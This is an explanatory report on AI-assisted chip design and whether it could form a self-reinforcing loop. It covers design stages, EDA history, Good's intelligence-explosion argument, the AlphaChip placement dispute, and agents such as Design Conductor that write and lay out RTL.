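# Can AI-assisted chip design become a self-reinforcing loop?

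## How is a chip designed, and what would it mean for the loop with AI to close?

AI-assisted chip design uses machine learning, and more recently AI agents that operate engineering software, to help design integrated circuits. Some of these circuits are accelerators, chips that run one class of computation, now mostly neural networks. AI systems are trained and run on accelerators, so AI could help engineers design a better chip, which could be used to train a better AI, which could then help design the next chip. Some engineers and investors expect this loop to speed itself up, while others expect people or factories to keep setting its pace. It is hard to judge who is right without knowing the steps in chip design, because every step that waits for a person or a factory lengthens each turn of the loop.

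### From idea to data centre

Jalapeño, an accelerator for large language models, went through most of the sequence between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June and said its own team designed the architecture, the chip company Broadcom contributed the silicon implementation and networking, and the manufacturer Celestica handled the boards and racks.

The team first had to decide what workload the chip would run. OpenAI chose inference, the work of answering requests with a model that has already been trained, and gave special weight to interactive agents, which take many steps in sequence and are slowed by a delay at any of them. Google's engineers chose training for the second generation of their accelerator, the TPU. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first TPU already handled serving models but not training them. Software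 has long helped with this choice by measuring where existing programs spend their time. It cannot measure programs that nobody has written yet, and *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that companies must forecast their workloads years ahead.

A specification then turns the aim into measurable requirements for throughput, delay and power. This is hard because a simple instruction can have several meanings. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of "preserve throughput", which can mean one transfer on every clock cycle, an average rate when traffic comes in bursts, or a guaranteed delay when the next component stalls. Software can check a requirement once somebody has written it in a formal language, but a person has to say which meaning the customer wanted.

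The next step is architecture, which means deciding which computing units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves. For decades, architects have used simulators to estimate the speed and energy use of candidate designs running sample programs. *When Classical Architecture Design Loops Break* (2026), a textbook chapter from Harvard, explains that the architect still picks the programs, decides which estimates to trust and chooses which risk to take.

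The second TPU shows what such a choice looks like. Its core is a grid of multipliers, and for the same peak arithmetic the team could have one grid of 256 by 256, four of 128 by 128 or sixteen of 64 by 64. Smaller grids are idle less because real matrices fill them better, but they reuse each number fewer times after fetching it. Norrie and colleagues report that utilisation was 1.6 times as high with 128 by 128 grids as with the 256 by 256 grid. Using 64 by 64 grids would have raised that only to 1.7 times while halving reuse again, so the team chose 128 by 128. They also estimated that a single chip would need 60 to 400 days for Google's production training jobs, so they gave it fast links to its neighbours and built machines of 256 chips.

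Engineers write the detailed design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog, which defines what the circuit does on each clock cycle. Verification, which checks that this code behaves as the specification requires, runs alongside. Simulators execute the RTL on test inputs, and formal tools prove or refute particular properties mathematically. People decide which situations to test, what the right answer would be, and when they have tested enough. After every correction, they test again in case it has broken something else. Experts interviewed for Huxiu's article estimated that RTL and verification take 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year design cycle for a complex logic chip.

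From this point, software does most of what would otherwise be done by hand. Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Place-and-route tools then give every gate and wire a position, which is the main part of physical design. All this software is called electronic design automation, or EDA. Columbia University slides from 2002 list synthesis, place-and-route and simulation tools as ordinary commercial products, so all three predate recent AI.

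Engineers set the targets for power, performance and area, and they are responsible for the result. Anna Goldie, who co-created Google's layout system AlphaChip, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that the TPU team divides the chip into dozens of blocks, each owned by a person or small group who is at fault if it fails. Problems found during physical design can also require changes to earlier work. If a signal cannot cross the chip in time, somebody may have to change the RTL and verify it again. A version that looks better after synthesis often turns out to be no better after place-and-route, and finding out can take days.

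Sign-off is the last set of checks before a chip's layout goes to the factory. Tools check whether the shapes in the layout obey the factory's rules, whether the layout matches the netlist, and whether signals arrive on time. A person then decides whether the results are good enough and, if so, releases the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Jalapeño's team used the standard EDA flow for sign-off, according to Huxiu, though AI had helped earlier. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who tested the chip, count about 16 months from when the team's first members were hired.

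After tape-out, the factory makes masks, the stencils that pattern the silicon. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for chip design, points out that a late error can force a "re-spin" with new masks. According to Huxiu, a re-spin adds months of delay and costs ten million dollars or more. Engineers therefore check a design extensively before tape-out and are reluctant to leave the final decision to anyone or anything that cannot be held responsible.

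The remaining steps are manufacturing, packaging and testing, which no design tool performs. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process. Packaging connects the finished silicon to its power supply and to the rest of the machine. Engineers then test the first samples, find out which faults software can work around, and decide whether to order volume production. In June 2026, samples of Jalapeño were running language models in the lab at their target speed and power. Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the company was still qualifying the chip for production and improving its software, and that it planned to begin deployment by the end of the year.

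### Sixty years of computers designing computers

Much of the software in that sequence has a long history. The Computer History Museum's *1966* traces EDA to IBM, where engineers used computers in the late 1950s to document the company's 700 series of machines. By 1966, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were drawing circuit modules on graphical displays, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into mask patterns. Koford then moved to Fairchild, where he and others wrote logic simulators, test generators and early place-and-route software.

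Practice lagged behind, and at Intel in the 1970s engineers still drew circuits by hand, transistor by transistor. Draftsmen turned the drawings into layouts, which computers stored and checked. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) is an insider's account of how this changed; Pat Gelsinger managed the design of the 486 processor. The number of transistors on a chip grew about fourfold with each major generation, and Intel could not hire engineers at that rate, so each project automated its most laborious task.

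| Intel processor | Year | Transistors | What software newly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | Simulated an RTL model, which engineers then translated into circuits by hand |
| 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Synthesised and laid out most of the control logic |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Took control logic all the way from RTL to layout |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | Proved that hand-drawn circuits matched the RTL |

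For the 386, Intel used a placement program from the University of California, Berkeley, that relied on simulated annealing. The program moves components at random, accepting some bad moves early to avoid getting stuck and fewer as it runs. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that the idea "seemed rather chaotic at best", but the layouts were good. Hand placement was declining elsewhere too, because circuits had come to contain too many elements, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*.

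Intel's teams were also keen to design the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines, so chips were already helping to make chips more than thirty years ago. But new processors did not arrive any faster as software took over more of the work. Those in Gelsinger and colleagues' full list date from 1971, 1974, 1978, 1982, 1985, 1989 and 1993, always three or four years apart.

Intel used the gain in productivity to design a bigger chip, not to finish one earlier. A team of about 100 people could design the 486, which had more than four times as many transistors as its predecessor. Once synthesis could handle the Pentium's control logic, the slow part was the datapath, the arithmetic circuitry that people still drew by hand, and the work of verifying the whole chip grew faster than the chip did. The cost of designing a chip on the newest process also rose, from about $30 million in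 2006 to more than $540 million in 2020, according to Semiconductor Industry Association estimates quoted in *When Classical Architecture Design Loops Break*.

This history may not predict the future well. Intel's engineers and their friends at Berkeley had to invent every one of those tools and persuade reluctant colleagues to use them. A machine that could also invent such tools would do more than a placement program does.

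### Good's argument and the three claims inside it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

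The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion requires more. Good's premises cover design but not manufacturing, and a better design has no effect until someone manufactures it. They also leave open how long each improvement takes and how large it is. People who talk about AI designing its own chips often overlook the same gaps, and treat three claims that need separate evidence as one.

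In the weakest sense, the loop closes when AI contributes to the chips it runs on, which already happens. OpenAI reports that its models helped the Jalapeño team to explore possible implementations, shorten the rounds of design and verification, and fit more arithmetic onto the chip. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in four generations of TPU. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told a 2026 conference that moving the company's library of up to 3,000 standard cells (the small ready-made circuits from which tools assemble a chip) to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that a program based on reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, now does it with better results than people got. It is harder to say how much time such help saves over a whole project.

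A much stronger claim is that the loop is closed, meaning that AI, without waiting for human engineers, designs the chips that will run its successors. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, offer a scale for this, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At level 0, people draw the design by hand, and at level 1, they use conventional algorithms. At level 2, AI predicts and advises while people drive the process. At level 3, agents write code, run the tools and fix errors while people monitor them. At level 4, people only state what they want, and AI takes the design all the way from RTL to a finished layout. When they wrote, no agent based on a language model had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. Dally would like to say "Design me a new GPU", go skiing for a couple of days and come back to a finished design, but he called that a long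 way off.

Even at level 4, a person still chooses the workload at the start of every round. Whether that matters depends on how long the choice takes and how often it is wrong. OpenAI's version of the cycle, which it calls a flywheel, involves even more people. Better chips lead to better models and then to better products, which bring in customers and the revenue to pay for the next chips. A cycle like this can run profitably for many years without being closed.

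The third claim is that the loop reinforces itself, with each round of improvement coming at least as fast as the one before. Closing the loop would not guarantee this. In an invented example, design takes 12 months, everything after tape-out takes another 12, and each new generation of AI halves the design time. The rounds then last 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, approaching 12, so the pace never quite doubles. If the time after tape-out halved as well, the rounds would last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and an endless series of them would fit into four years. Good's explosion looks like the second case. Faster rounds could also bring smaller gains, if improvements get harder to find.

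So AI's contribution is settled, and the argument is over the other two claims. Goldie and her co-founder Azalia Mirhoseini, whose company Ricursive Intelligence sells AI for chip design, argue that design is the bottleneck on computing power because AI methods change much faster than anyone can design chips for them. Their opponents say the bottleneck is engineering judgement, the difficulty of knowing what applications will need, or factories. *When Classical Architecture Design Loops Break* argues that feedback engineers can trust is what's scarce, and Wang expects that producing RTL faster will make the time spent on acceptance, fabrication and testing more apparent.

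## Does machine learning lay out chips better than engineers and conventional tools?

AlphaChip, whose layouts Google has used in four generations of TPU, does floorplanning, which is one part of physical design. A block of a modern accelerator contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and millions of standard cells. Floorplanning means deciding where each macro goes before the tools fit the cells and wires around them. Standard cells are so small that a program can treat them as points and calculate good positions with little error. Macros are too big to treat as points. They must not overlap, they get in the way of wires, and moving one can change the best place for all the others.

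There are more than 10^2,500 ways to arrange 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 squares, according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper on the method that Google later named AlphaChip. The paper's figure for the game of Go is 10^360.

Evaluating a floorplan is also slow. After an engineer arranges the macros, commercial tools need up to 72 hours to evaluate the result. The engineer studies the tools' reports and tries again, or asks the people who wrote the RTL to change the RTL. This can go on for months.

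### How AlphaChip places a block

AlphaChip treats floorplanning as a game in which each move places one macro. The program divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest so that it places the big ones while there is still room. For each macro, a neural network gives every square a probability. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap others or make the area too dense, then picks one of the rest according to the probabilities.

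To choose well, the network needs information about which components are connected. A graph neural network provides this by representing every macro and every cluster of standard cells as a list of numbers, initially its type, size and position. Each connection has a list too. The graph neural network recalculates each connection's numbers from those of the two components it joins, then each component's numbers from the average of its connections, and repeats this several times. A component's numbers then carry information about its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this part to predict the scores of 10,000 finished placements, so it had learned something about good layouts before it was used to help make one.

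Once all the macros are down, a simpler algorithm positions the clusters of standard cells. It treats wires as springs that pull connected clusters together, and adds a repulsive force to stop them piling up. Only then does the program calculate a reward:

R = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adding its width to its height. Congestion is the average crowding of wires in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how full the grid squares are. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make moves that lead to high rewards more likely, and the process repeats.

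Older placement programs start from scratch on every design, but AlphaChip can apply what it learns from one block to the next. Google pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours.

### Why a high score can go with a slow chip

The reward is a stand-in for what engineers want, which is good power, performance and area once the tools have routed the wires. Measuring those directly can take hours or days per attempt, which is too slow when the network needs tens of thousands of scored attempts to learn from. Shorter wires should help because they have less resistance and capacitance, which reduces delay and energy use. *See it to Place it* (2026), a paper on placing macros with models that handle both images and text, defends wire length on these grounds. It adds that the final results also depend on many later steps, so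 they are not a clean measure of macro placement either.

But a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows. A program could earn a better score for a slower chip by shortening ten thousand wires on faster paths and lengthening one on the slowest path. Placing macros close together to shorten the estimated wires can also leave too little room for the real wires to take direct routes.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, accepted by a journal in December 2025, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested how well the score predicts final results. They completed the layouts for 30 of AlphaChip's placements of Ariane, an open-source processor core, and compared the ranking by score with the ranking by each final result. The correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for routed wire length and 0.32 for power, but only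 0.05 for the worst timing violation and 0.09 for the total of all timing violations.

All 30 placements had fairly good scores, so the score may still separate bad layouts from decent ones. AlphaChip's creators also point out that machine learning often trains on targets only loosely related to the real goal, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. A loose link may be enough for training, but a better score is then only weak evidence of a faster chip.

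### The dispute over AlphaChip

The original test compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with the ones Google's engineers had made by hand for the previous TPU. Engineers track how far the latest signal misses its deadline and the total lateness of all late signals, and lower is better on every measure in the test.

| TPU block | Worst lateness, picoseconds (engineers / AlphaChip) | Total lateness, nanoseconds (engineers / AlphaChip) | Power, watts (engineers / AlphaChip) |
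|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 3.56 / 3.13 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 |

AlphaChip's layouts had lower worst-case lateness than the engineers' on all five blocks, but total lateness was higher on three blocks and power was higher on two. The clearest gain was on block 2, where AlphaChip also reduced the area by 16%. Mirhoseini and colleagues called its layouts "superior or comparable" to the engineers', a fair summary of the table. They also tested RePlAce, an academic placement program, and judged three of its five layouts unusable, though they ran it without its timing-driven mode.

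This was good evidence that a learned program could match experts on real blocks of a commercial chip, but weaker evidence that learning was the best way to do so. The blocks were few and confidential, the engineers' figures may have come from a slightly different version of the evaluation software, and the measurements stopped before detailed routing.

Outsiders could not repeat the test on the same blocks. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues therefore tested the program on other designs for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), after reconstructing the parts whose source code Google had not published. They found that human experts and simulated annealing, the random-move method that Intel used for the 386, generally did better than the program.

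Markov (2023) went further in *The False Dawn*. He combined this study with an unpublished one by a team inside Google and concluded that AlphaChip performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was slower as well. He added that no reinforcement-learning method had reached the top five in an open research contest in 2023. A later version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, repeats his complaint that the *Nature* paper withheld key steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. Markov's work is a meta-analysis, so its conclusions about layout quality depend mostly on the two studies he combined.

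Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Markov had co-written the unpublished study, and that a Google committee had found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. They said the published study had not tested their method at all. It had skipped pre-training, used 26 processes to gather experience where Google used 512, used half as many GPUs and stopped training too early. Its designs also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's blocks used processes below 7 nanometres. The lack of pre-training was the most serious objection. On Ariane, Google's network needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it could produce in six hours with it. They likened the test to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game.

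*Nature* had opened an investigation in September 2023 and sent the paper through a second peer review. A year later it published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That helps to answer Markov's suggestions of misconduct, but it does not show whether another program would have produced better layouts. Google released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks alongside the addendum. This is more useful for comparing layouts, because outsiders could now test the method with the pre-training that had been missing.

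Cheng and colleagues did so in their updated assessment. They used 256 computing processes to gather experience, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in an academic 7-nanometre manufacturing process. On the one test case Google had published, their runs scored better than Google's reference run, which suggests they were running the program properly. They then laid out three open-source designs in three manufacturing processes each, took all nine layouts through detailed routing with commercial tools, and measured the results. The table gives the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, in the 7-nanometre process.

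| Method | Routed wire, metres | Total lateness, nanoseconds | Hours to place macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 | 240 | 0.7 |
| Human expert | 6.5 | 357 | under 12 |

AlphaChip's layouts had less total lateness than simulated annealing's in most of the nine cases, though annealing's had shorter wires in seven. Cadence's placer produced layouts with shorter wires than AlphaChip's in all nine cases and less total lateness in six. The human experts' layouts had less total lateness than AlphaChip's in all nine.

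Some of these differences are due to chance. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, so a single run on a small design is weak evidence. Simulated annealing's results varied less and were better on average. Cheng and colleagues also tested a design four times the size of Ariane, with 532 macros, because Google had said it used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. AlphaChip took 189 hours, and its estimated wire length was 14% greater than simulated annealing achieved in ten hours and 28% greater than Cadence's placer achieved in five minutes.

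The new results also no longer support one of the old criticisms. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip benefited from positions that a commercial tool had already calculated for the standard cells. With the newer version, that advantage disappeared, as Goldie and colleagues had predicted.

Google can still object that its network was trained on TPU blocks and may do better on similar ones. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer version of AlphaChip that places standard cells with a better algorithm, because they wanted to test the method in the *Nature* paper. Most people in this dispute have a stake in it. Cheng and Kahng helped to write RePlAce, and Goldie and her co-authors created AlphaChip. Goldie and her co-authors also note that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. These interests are a good reason to give most weight to Cheng and colleagues' experiments,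 which anyone with the software can repeat.

Google's use of AlphaChip in its own chips is another kind of evidence. According to Goldie and colleagues, Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and adopted seven in its Axion processors. The people responsible for those chips had strong reasons to reject bad layouts, and they took a long time to trust the program. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip's advantage over the TPU team grew with each generation, but that advantage is in wire length, which the program learns to minimise.

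Google also ran a blind test in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the final results without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial placers. AlphaChip beat one placer by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This test is the strongest evidence in AlphaChip's favour because it used the right blocks and the right measurements, but outsiders can't check it, and it is more than six years old.

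AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for commercial accelerators, and in 2020 they were probably better than most that Google's engineers made by hand. Nobody has publicly shown that AlphaChip beats a good conventional placer, and on the designs where outsiders could run both, the conventional placer usually did better.

### Newer placers and better targets

Later research has focused more on final results, such as timing after routing. In *PPAPlace*, Chen (2026) cites recent benchmarking in which estimated wire length had almost no correlation with timing after routing. All six AI placers tested gave worse power, performance and area than the baseline, a hierarchical placement program. Chen then measured ten circuits at four stages of the design flow to find out how early the final timing could be predicted. Neither wire length nor timing estimates made before routing ranked the layouts well.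 Measurements taken after global routing, a rough plan of where the wires will go, offered the best compromise between accuracy and computation. Chen used these measurements to train a network that predicts the final results from the positions of the macros and standard cells.

*PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to reason about macro positions, and reports results after full routing. On eight designs, the system had the least lateness of any method whose layout obeyed the manufacturing rules. For Ariane, total lateness was 0.35 nanoseconds, against about 4.6 for both RTL-MP, a conventional program, and ChiPFormer, a learned one. The gains were smaller on a network controller where macros filled only 14% of the area, because later tools had more freedom to make up for a mediocre floorplan. These post-routing results are better evidence for AI placement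 than a wire-length score, but neither RTL-MP nor ChiPFormer is a commercial placer of the kind that beat AlphaChip.

### Programs that tune or operate the whole flow

Commercial tools such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus leave placement and routing to existing software and use machine learning to find better settings for it. These settings include how tightly to pack the cells and how much effort to spend on timing. An engineer would normally choose values from experience, study the result and try others. A tuning program repeats this process many times and learns which changes help. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DSO.ai as exploring the settings for placement, the clock network and routing, and Cerebrus as reusing what it has learned on earlier designs.

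A tuning program has an advantage over AlphaChip's approach because it can judge each attempt by the layout tools' own results. But each attempt may require a long run, and the program can find only layouts that the existing tools can make. Engineers also have to define its goals and the settings it may change. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much better the resulting layouts are. Goldie and colleagues say that standard licences forbid customers to publish comparisons with commercial tools, though Cadence and Synopsys have since relaxed their rules enough for Cheng and colleagues to publish their scripts.

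OpenLayout does more of the engineer's job by using language models to operate commercial layout software, starting from a finished netlist. One agent plans the work, another writes and runs commands, a third extracts the important numbers from the software's long reports, and two more fix errors and improve the result. They can go back to an earlier step when a later one fails. They also have written instructions for each stage and tool, drawn from the experience of senior engineers.

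Those instructions make the model much more accurate. On short tasks with one of the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly on the first attempt 19% of the time. Its success rate rose to 60% when it could look things up in manuals, and to 80% with OpenLayout. Many of the mistakes it made without either aid were small, such as a wrong parameter. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples because most scripts for these tools are private.

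They then gave OpenLayout ten complete designs in TSMC's 28-nanometre process, from a 176-cell lift controller to a 1.5-million-cell version of Nvidia's open-source NVDLA accelerator. It took all ten through routing, using the tools 53 times on average. Six met their timing targets and broke none of the manufacturing rules that the software checked. A small communications controller missed its timing target, and the three largest designs still had 19, 85 and 125 rule violations. OpenLayout also can't yet check that a layout matches its netlist, which is part of sign-off, so none of the ten was ready for a factory.

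That is progress towards automating the routine work of physical design, at least on small blocks. But Li and colleagues compared their system only with other ways of using language models, so we don't know whether it lays out chips better than an engineer would with the same software on the same ten designs.

### How much time does it save?

Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours that take people weeks or months. The *Nature* paper reports six hours to place the macros of one block, using 16 GPUs and their supporting processors and not counting pre-training. The months cover a whole process in which engineers repeatedly try a floorplan, wait for the tools to run, and sometimes have the RTL changed. AlphaChip shortens the first step of each round. Someone still has to evaluate the layout, and if the RTL makes the timing impossible to meet, rearranging the macros won't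 help.

When Cheng and colleagues timed the placement itself, human experts needed less than 12 hours for each design. AlphaChip needed between 36 and 113 hours, on hardware that the researchers estimated to be about 2.6 times slower than Google's. Cadence's placer took between two minutes and two hours. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, they put AlphaChip's total computing at 21,507 processor-hours, against 896 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's placer. The experts were not preparing a product for manufacture, so the 12-hour figure does not apply to a TPU block. Still, a conventional program can also spare engineers months of placing macros by hand, and it uses far less computing than AlphaChip.

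Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that their method could save thousands of hours of human effort on each generation of chip. At about 2,000 working hours a year, that is a few engineer-years, which is useful but small for a project with a large team. It would not necessarily make tape-out earlier, because different people work on the dozens of blocks in a TPU at the same time and tape-out has to wait for the slowest block. A delay in RTL or verification can also hold up all of the blocks. Neither Google DeepMind nor Goldie and colleagues reported how many weeks AlphaChip removed from any TPU's schedule.

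Fast placement could save more time at the start of a project. Architects have to choose a design long before they see its layout, and Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that evaluating a single candidate accurately used to take months of human effort. If a program could lay out each candidate overnight, architects could compare dozens and avoid some expensive late changes. For this purpose, the layouts would have to be good enough to show which architecture is better after routing, but they would not need to beat an expert's.

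## What can AI agents now design on their own?

OpenLayout and AlphaChip both start from a finished circuit. Someone first has to write and check the RTL for that circuit, which takes about half of a typical project. In 2026, several teams gave this work to AI agents as well. The agents started from a written description and produced either a layout or a working circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture and often use to test designs.

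In 2023, language models needed far more help. In a project called Chip-Chat, an engineer designed a small 8-bit processor by talking it through with GPT-4. *GPT4AIGChip* (2023) describes a system that produced AI accelerators from requests in ordinary language, after its creators had split the design into modules that a model could handle.

An AI agent can run chip design tools itself, whereas a model in a chat window needs a person to run its Verilog through them and report the errors. The agent reads the specification, writes RTL and tests, runs the simulator or layout software, reads the reports and revises its work. It can repeat this cycle for days.

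### A processor from 219 words

The most detailed account of this cycle comes from Verkor, which builds a chip-design agent. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent turned a 219-word requirements document for a RISC-V processor into a finished layout within 12 hours. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a list of commands that anyone may build a processor to execute.

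The document specified a five-stage pipeline, so that the processor could work on five instructions at once. It also set a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and an average of no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Within those limits, the agent had to make the processor score as high as possible on CoreMark, a short standard test of processor speed. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

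The agent first wrote a design proposal. A subordinate agent reviewed the multiplier plan by tracing instructions through the pipeline one clock cycle at a time, in cases such as a multiplication next to a branch, and reported two major concerns. The main agent then wrote each module with its own tests and corrected it until it passed. After joining the modules, it ran the same programs on its processor and on Spike and compared the results.

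In one test, the new processor should have written to register 2 but wrote to register 5. The agent converted the simulator's record of every signal into a table, wrote a Python script to search it, and traced the fault to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and it executed that instruction instead of discarding it.

Once the design passed all the test programs, the agent ran it through OpenROAD, a free set of layout tools, and changed the RTL to shorten the slowest paths in the timing reports. It took several versions to layout. Some lost two clock cycles whenever a program took a branch. Others lost only one, and although their slowest path was longer, the agent found that they could still run fast enough.

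The best version, VerCore, met its timing requirements at 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, and scored 3261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues say that score matches the Intel Celeron SU2300, a laptop processor that they date to 2011. They stopped the agent after a fixed amount of computing, so it might have improved the design further with more.

Both figures come from software, because nobody has manufactured VerCore. Its layout follows ASAP7, a set of 7-nanometre rules that researchers wrote for universities and that no factory uses. The Celeron comparison is based on one small test. VerCore can add and multiply whole numbers but has no instructions for division or floating-point arithmetic, and its layout leaves out the caches.

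The design is also not new. Five-stage pipelines are standard textbook material, and some people in the industry suggested that the model had seen open-source RISC-V processors in its training data. The Verkor team calls this objection specious in *Design Conductor 2.0*, its report on the next version of the agent. The objection is hard to rule out from VerCore alone, but the debugging record shows that the agent did more than copy.

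Verkor's own software may not be essential either. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* reports a similar result from an independent researcher with one workstation and a consumer subscription to a language model. His five-stage processor reached 1.55 GHz under the same academic rules, although its instruction set is slightly smaller and lacks multiplication. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from general-purpose models, which improve whether or not anyone is working on chips.

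Krishna and colleagues describe several of the agent's mistakes. It sometimes treated Verilog like software that runs line by line, although Verilog describes circuits that all operate at the same time. It once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would give a shorter path on the chip. When a version missed its timing target, the agent began rebuilding the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected these errors using the tools' reports, but this took extra computing.

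Gaps in the requirements caused bigger problems. The agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor when the requirements lacked the line limiting cycles per instruction. When that line was included, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked its own progress. This kind of omission is easy to make, and a simulator won't flag it because the slower processor still gives correct answers.

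### An accelerator in 80 hours

The Verkor team rebuilt the agent around models released in April 2026 and gave it harder tasks. The largest was VerTQ, an accelerator for part of the work of running a language model. As a language model writes, it stores numbers about all the earlier text to avoid recalculating them, and this store can fill a lot of memory. Google's TurboQuant algorithm compresses the store. VerTQ sits between the processor and the memory, shrinks the store to less than a quarter of its size, and performs attention, the step in which the model weighs the earlier text, without first decompressing the store.

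The team knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent is unlikely to have had a finished example to copy. It had a brief of about a page, the papers on the algorithm, and a working software version to test against. In roughly 80 hours, it chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the simulated accelerator to a standard program for serving language models, and laid out the design for a large FPGA.

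The agent spent much of that time on arithmetic. It used 16-bit numbers where it could, to save space, so its results differed slightly from those of the software. Each difference could have been harmless rounding or a real fault, so the agent had to trace every one. Most were harmless, but one came from a circuit for calculating exponentials, which was badly wrong for some inputs. The agent fixed it by using a more accurate formula.

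VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units. The tools estimate that its FPGA layout runs at 125 MHz, and its area of 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16-nanometre process is also an estimate. All the tests took place in simulation. Because it lacked servers, the agent could test all 36 layers of a small Qwen model with only 64 tokens (words or parts of words), while in use the accelerator would have to handle many thousands.

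The agent completed three smaller designs as well. The running times below follow from the ratios that the team published.

| Design | Running time, hours | Cost of the language model (VerCore = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore, with the first version of the agent | 12 | 1 |
| Unit for adding and subtracting 32-bit numbers | 9 | 2.1 |
| New feature for an existing network switch | 4 | 0.8 |
| AES encryption core | 48 | 4 |
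| VerTQ | 80 | 12 |

The adder is tiny but cost twice as much as a whole processor, mostly because the agent wrote thorough tests for it, with 918,000 cases. It runs at 896 MHz on its FPGA, faster than the FPGA maker's commercial equivalent. The switch feature cost the least. People had specified it in the most detail, down to the format of each packet and the number of adders, so the agent had less to try out.

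Those instructions also affect how much credit the agent deserves. The engineers had told it that the FPGA version of the AES core would be slow in the new 7-nanometre process, and that it should break the core's lookup tables into many pipeline stages. The agent did that well, and reached 3.2 GHz under the academic rules. The team finds it interesting that the agent chose quite different structures for the FPGA and the 7-nanometre layout, but the idea of splitting the tables came from the engineers.

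### Redwood on an FPGA and Redwood on paper

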